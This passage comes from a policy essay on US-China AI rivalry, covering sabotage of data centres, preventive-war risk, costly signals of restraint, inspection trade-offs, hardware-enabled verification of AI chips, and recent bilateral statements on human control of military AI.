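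Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy as an option for the United States, which could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, and it would be most dangerous against a rival already close to despair. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

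### When limited sabotage stays limited

Iran's attacks on AWS did not test these threats, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the United States was already bombing it, and the data centres were in third countries. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran computing for the American military there, and did not say they were trying to slow American AI. An American contractor told reporters that the government kept its more sensitive military data inside the United States.

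Sabotage with a limited aim could still escalate. If a data centre also supports military planning or communications, its owner may take an attack on it for the start of a larger war, as with an attack on an early-warning satellite. Housing frontier AI research in separate buildings would make a limited aim easier to recognise, though governments that rely on AI for defence might not want to separate research from military work.

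Sabotage is more likely to stay limited when it kills nobody and the victim can keep quiet about it, as Iran largely could after Stuxnet and Syria could after the Israeli air strike in 2007. A strike on an American-owned site abroad may also be less provocative than one in Virginia or Texas. These conditions favour small attacks, which would do little harm to a large country with many data centres. Attacking hundreds of sites at once might work, but it would look very much like the start of total war.

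The victim will also watch what the attacker does next. If the attacker destroys the victim's largest cluster and then pauses its own most advanced work, the victim can believe that the aim was to keep a balance. If the attacker continues that work, the strike looks like part of a bid for dominance, and the victim has as strong a reason to retaliate as the attacker had to strike.

Because most damage only causes delay, a state that relied on sabotage would have to repeat it, and the risk of total war would accumulate. If each open cyberattack carried a 1 percent risk of total war, as in the table, one attack a month for three years would carry a combined risk of about 30 percent. That is higher than the 20 percent risk that made a single missile strike seem too dangerous.

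## Reassurance, agreed limits and verification

A state considering an attack compares war with what it expects from peace. A threat of total war makes attacking look worse, but it doesn't improve what the state expects from peace. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that reassurance cannot be separated from deterrence, citing Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor out of desperation. He adds that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

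### How much danger a rival will tolerate

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They call this policy "restraint". It differs from a halt to superintelligence or a balance of AI power because the leading state may still acquire the dominant technology.

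In the model, a rival can start a preventive war, with a loss of *c*, or wait. If it waits, there is a chance *p* that the leading state will turn aggressive and end the rival's independence, a loss of *V*. Waiting is better only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. If the rival would lose 100 units by going to war and 1,000 by losing its independence, it will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent.

A rival's estimate of the danger may stay below that limit even if it has little trust in the leading state. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would abuse its position. The overall danger is 7.5 percent, so the rival waits. If progress in AI made the first two certain, the danger would rise to 30 percent and the rival would attack, even though American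 intentions had not changed.

The model assumes that a preventive war always stops the leading state. If it works only with probability *s*, the limit becomes *c*/(*sV*).

| Cost of war to the rival | Chance that the attack works | Greatest danger the rival will tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 25% | 40% |
| 400 | 100% | 40% |
| 400 | 25% | Any danger, however high |

A rival that puts the danger at 30 percent attacks in the first case and waits in the others. The prospect of total war raises *c*, well-protected data centres lower *s*, and reassurance lowers *p*. A leading state whose AI industry is hard to destroy therefore doesn't need to offer as much reassurance.

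Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of such reassurance is to spare the United States a war that would be very costly even if it won. This is their reply to Americans who may regard reassurance as a concession to an enemy. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

### Promises that cost something

A state loses nothing by giving a private assurance, so an aggressive state would give one as readily as a restrained state. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of costly signal, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

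| Signal | When the leading state pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems respect other states' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Years of further spending on that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets left with a third party |

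Sunk costs and installment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose the leading state would lose 100 units in a preventive war, and an aggressive government would gain 500 by dominating its rival. A restrained government would give up as much as 100 units to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 600, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the sacrifice.

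Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change the leading state's later incentives. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 500 by breaking its promise. If the penalty is at least 500, even that government has no reason to break it, so the rival does not need to find out which kind of government it faces. If the penalty is only 300, an aggressive government will break the promise and still gain 200.

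### When power and intentions change

The first obstacle is that a promise made while a state is weak may not bind it once it is strong. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, the same commitment problem that can lead a declining state to preventive war. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy if the country gains by it, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. A deposit to guarantee the promise would also lose force, since one worth 5 percent of the economy today would be worth only 0.5 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

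The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and old ones may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Suppose each change of government has a 1 in 20 chance of bringing in leaders who would abuse such power. The chance that this has happened at least once is 9.75 percent after two changes, just below the 10 percent limit in the first row of the earlier table, and about 14 percent after three. A promise can therefore fail to prevent a war even if every current official means it.

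Domestic institutions could make a change of mind slower and more visible. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, or tighten the rules that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, since it could involve no troops and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

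Reassurance may need to last only until the rival catches up. If the rival expects to do so within ten years, it needs to trust the leading state only for that long.

### Removing the option to attack

A state could go further and make itself unable to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. For example, American developers could build AI systems that reliably refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers currently cannot guarantee such refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. Even a system that always refused such requests might contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

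A reducible cost can nearly remove the option of attacking. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival, so the United States would have to overpower the host at the same time to keep them. But Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggest that somebody else might destroy the chips first.

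Engineers might also design weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Each side would want to know how to fool the weapon's sensors, so a simpler restriction, such as making a missile switch off when it crosses a certain border, would be easier to agree on. The rival would still need to know that the restricted weapons made up most of the arsenal and that nobody could remove the restriction.

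Another proposed mechanism would automatically cut the power to a state's military data centres if it detected that the state had launched a first strike. Like a doomsday machine, it could be triggered by false evidence, so an enemy that could fake a first strike by the state could disarm it without firing a shot. Patell and Guest describe all these mechanisms as speculative and think it very unlikely that Washington would accept them today. Their more modest measures suit a rival that is worried but unsure better than one that already expects to be dominated.

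### Surviving the transition

Two strategies from RAND researchers would rely mainly on resilience. One, Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, and Frelinger and Mueller say it is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

Michael Mazarr's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also centres on resilience, but it adds a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. This pledge would replace the threats of sabotage that MAIM relies on. Each country would also watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr calls the result a "Resilient Equilibrium" and compares its effect to that of a secure second strike, because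 an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

Mazarr accepts that states trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His proposed pledge is weak by the standard of costly signalling unless breaking it brings some penalty. Resilience makes the pledge easier to keep, because a state gives up little by promising not to launch an attack that would probably fail.

The two strategies depend differently on how AGI arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields, so no single moment gives one side complete dominance. If a breakthrough came suddenly, the pledge would be under the most strain when it mattered most, as he partly acknowledges. Frelinger and Mueller want measures that are useful whatever course the technology takes. But resilience cannot reassure a rival about what the leading state will do with AGI, and may even alarm the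 rival.

Mueller warns in his earlier chapter that reassuring a rival can conflict with a state's own security. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also make the recipient more capable of attacking. He finds fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and in better methods of identifying who carried out a covert attack, since neither threatens anyone.

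### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Two states that agree to limit their weapons or AI projects will each want proof that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main difficulty is often that inspections reveal too much. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show inspectors where the inspected state's forces are weak and how to attack them.

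Suppose a state would gain 50 units by secretly building forbidden weapons and lose 100 if inspectors caught it. Cheating would leave it worse off on average if the chance of detection is above 33 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 60 to the inspecting state, while an attack would be worth 20 plus 1 for every percentage point in the chance of detection, because more thorough inspections reveal better targets. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if the chance of detection is at most 40 percent. A deal can work if that chance is between 33 and 40 percent. If the same inspections revealed twice as much about targets, the upper limit would fall to 20 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, and no deal could work.

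Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state can allow more inspections. This result assumes that inspections cost almost nothing.

Iraq shows how dangerous the trade-off can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. His obstruction made outsiders think he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

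Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted wider inspections partly because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was small, as in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles.

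### Inspecting a data centre

How severe the trade-off is for a data centre depends on what the agreement limits. Satellites can detect a very large building and its power supply, so a limit on size might need few inspectors. A limit on what the chips compute would need much closer access, and inspectors might then see the code, the training data and the military work at the site. They could also learn which power lines or cooling equipment an attacker would need to destroy to shut down the whole centre. Limits on size are therefore safer to verify, but better algorithms could make them less meaningful.

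In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and it is so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn far more than whether a state was complying. They therefore reject the idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI models. States could admit nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant revealed little about their conventional forces.

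One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry a digital mark, use distinct hardware or run on separate networks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year. Clear separation would make military systems easier for an attacker to find, but it would also help an attacker that wanted to spare civilian sites.

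Vaynman and Volpe argue that such a cartel could work only if no one could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. The cartel might therefore ease ordinary military competition, but it would be least workable when a state feared that a rival was about to dominate it.

### What hardware could prove

A chip that recorded its own activity could ease the trade-off, because inspectors would need to see less. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor. This processor could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. Without handing over its models or their code, a state might then prove that a data centre had not trained a model above an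 agreed size.

Both sides would first have to trust the processor. Researchers have long suspected the American National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards, so China would have good reason to examine an American design closely. Each side could make its own processor, and the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. An international body would also have to watch the factories and test finished chips.

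Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about 1 chip in 1,000. If the tests always recognise a compromised chip, an attacker who slipped 5,000 of them into the supply would have a 99.3 percent chance of being caught. That chance falls to 63 percent with 1,000 compromised chips and to under 10 percent with 100. Testing at this rate gives fair protection against secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but almost none against copying an existing model out of the system, which may take only one compromised chip.

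The hardware also could not detect chips that never had the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and want intelligence agencies to search for anything missing from it. That would bring back part of the trade-off, because an attacker could use a complete register of data centres as a list of targets. Even perfect records could not show what a government intended to do with a permitted model, or whether it would leave the agreement once it was ahead. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

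### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and says the official Chinese summary echoed it. China had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

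In a crisis, the 2024 statement might make an American president less afraid that an automated Chinese system would launch missiles by itself. The president would still not know whether a particular alarm was real, and software could still determine which evidence and options leaders on both sides saw. Neither government can verify from outside that the other is keeping its promise. The statement also does not cover the cyberattacks and conventional strikes that might start the crisis.

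The second written commitment followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts from both governments, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported at the time that neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it.

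VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on which incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other would be a likely reason to call. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such events. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

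How much a call reassures depends on how likely an attacker would be to make the same one. Suppose an AI agent disrupts American warning networks, and Washington puts the chance that this is the start of a Chinese attack at 10 percent. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If an innocent government would call 90 percent of the time and an attacker 60 percent of the time, the call lowers the chance of an attack only to about 7 percent. If Beijing also sends technical records, and an innocent government would provide both the call and the records 90 percent of the time but an attacker could do so only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

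Silence would then be much more alarming than if no channel existed. If Washington expected those records and received nothing, the estimated chance of an attack would rise from 10 to 51 percent. An innocent government might fail to call because it had not yet heard from the company involved, or because its officials were afraid to admit a mistake. Regular practice could reduce this danger. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency arises.

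### What officials say the leaders agreed

Trump and Xi made the broadest promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

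China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a human would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation.

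How closely humans must approve strikes would matter in a fast conventional clash. Officers who had to confirm each strike might have time to notice that two automated systems were provoking each other, but if a commander could approve a week of operations in advance, the machines could escalate just as quickly as before. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without an agreed text, the two sides could also disagree during a crisis about what they had promised.

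Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". At the same press conference, Trump repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring.
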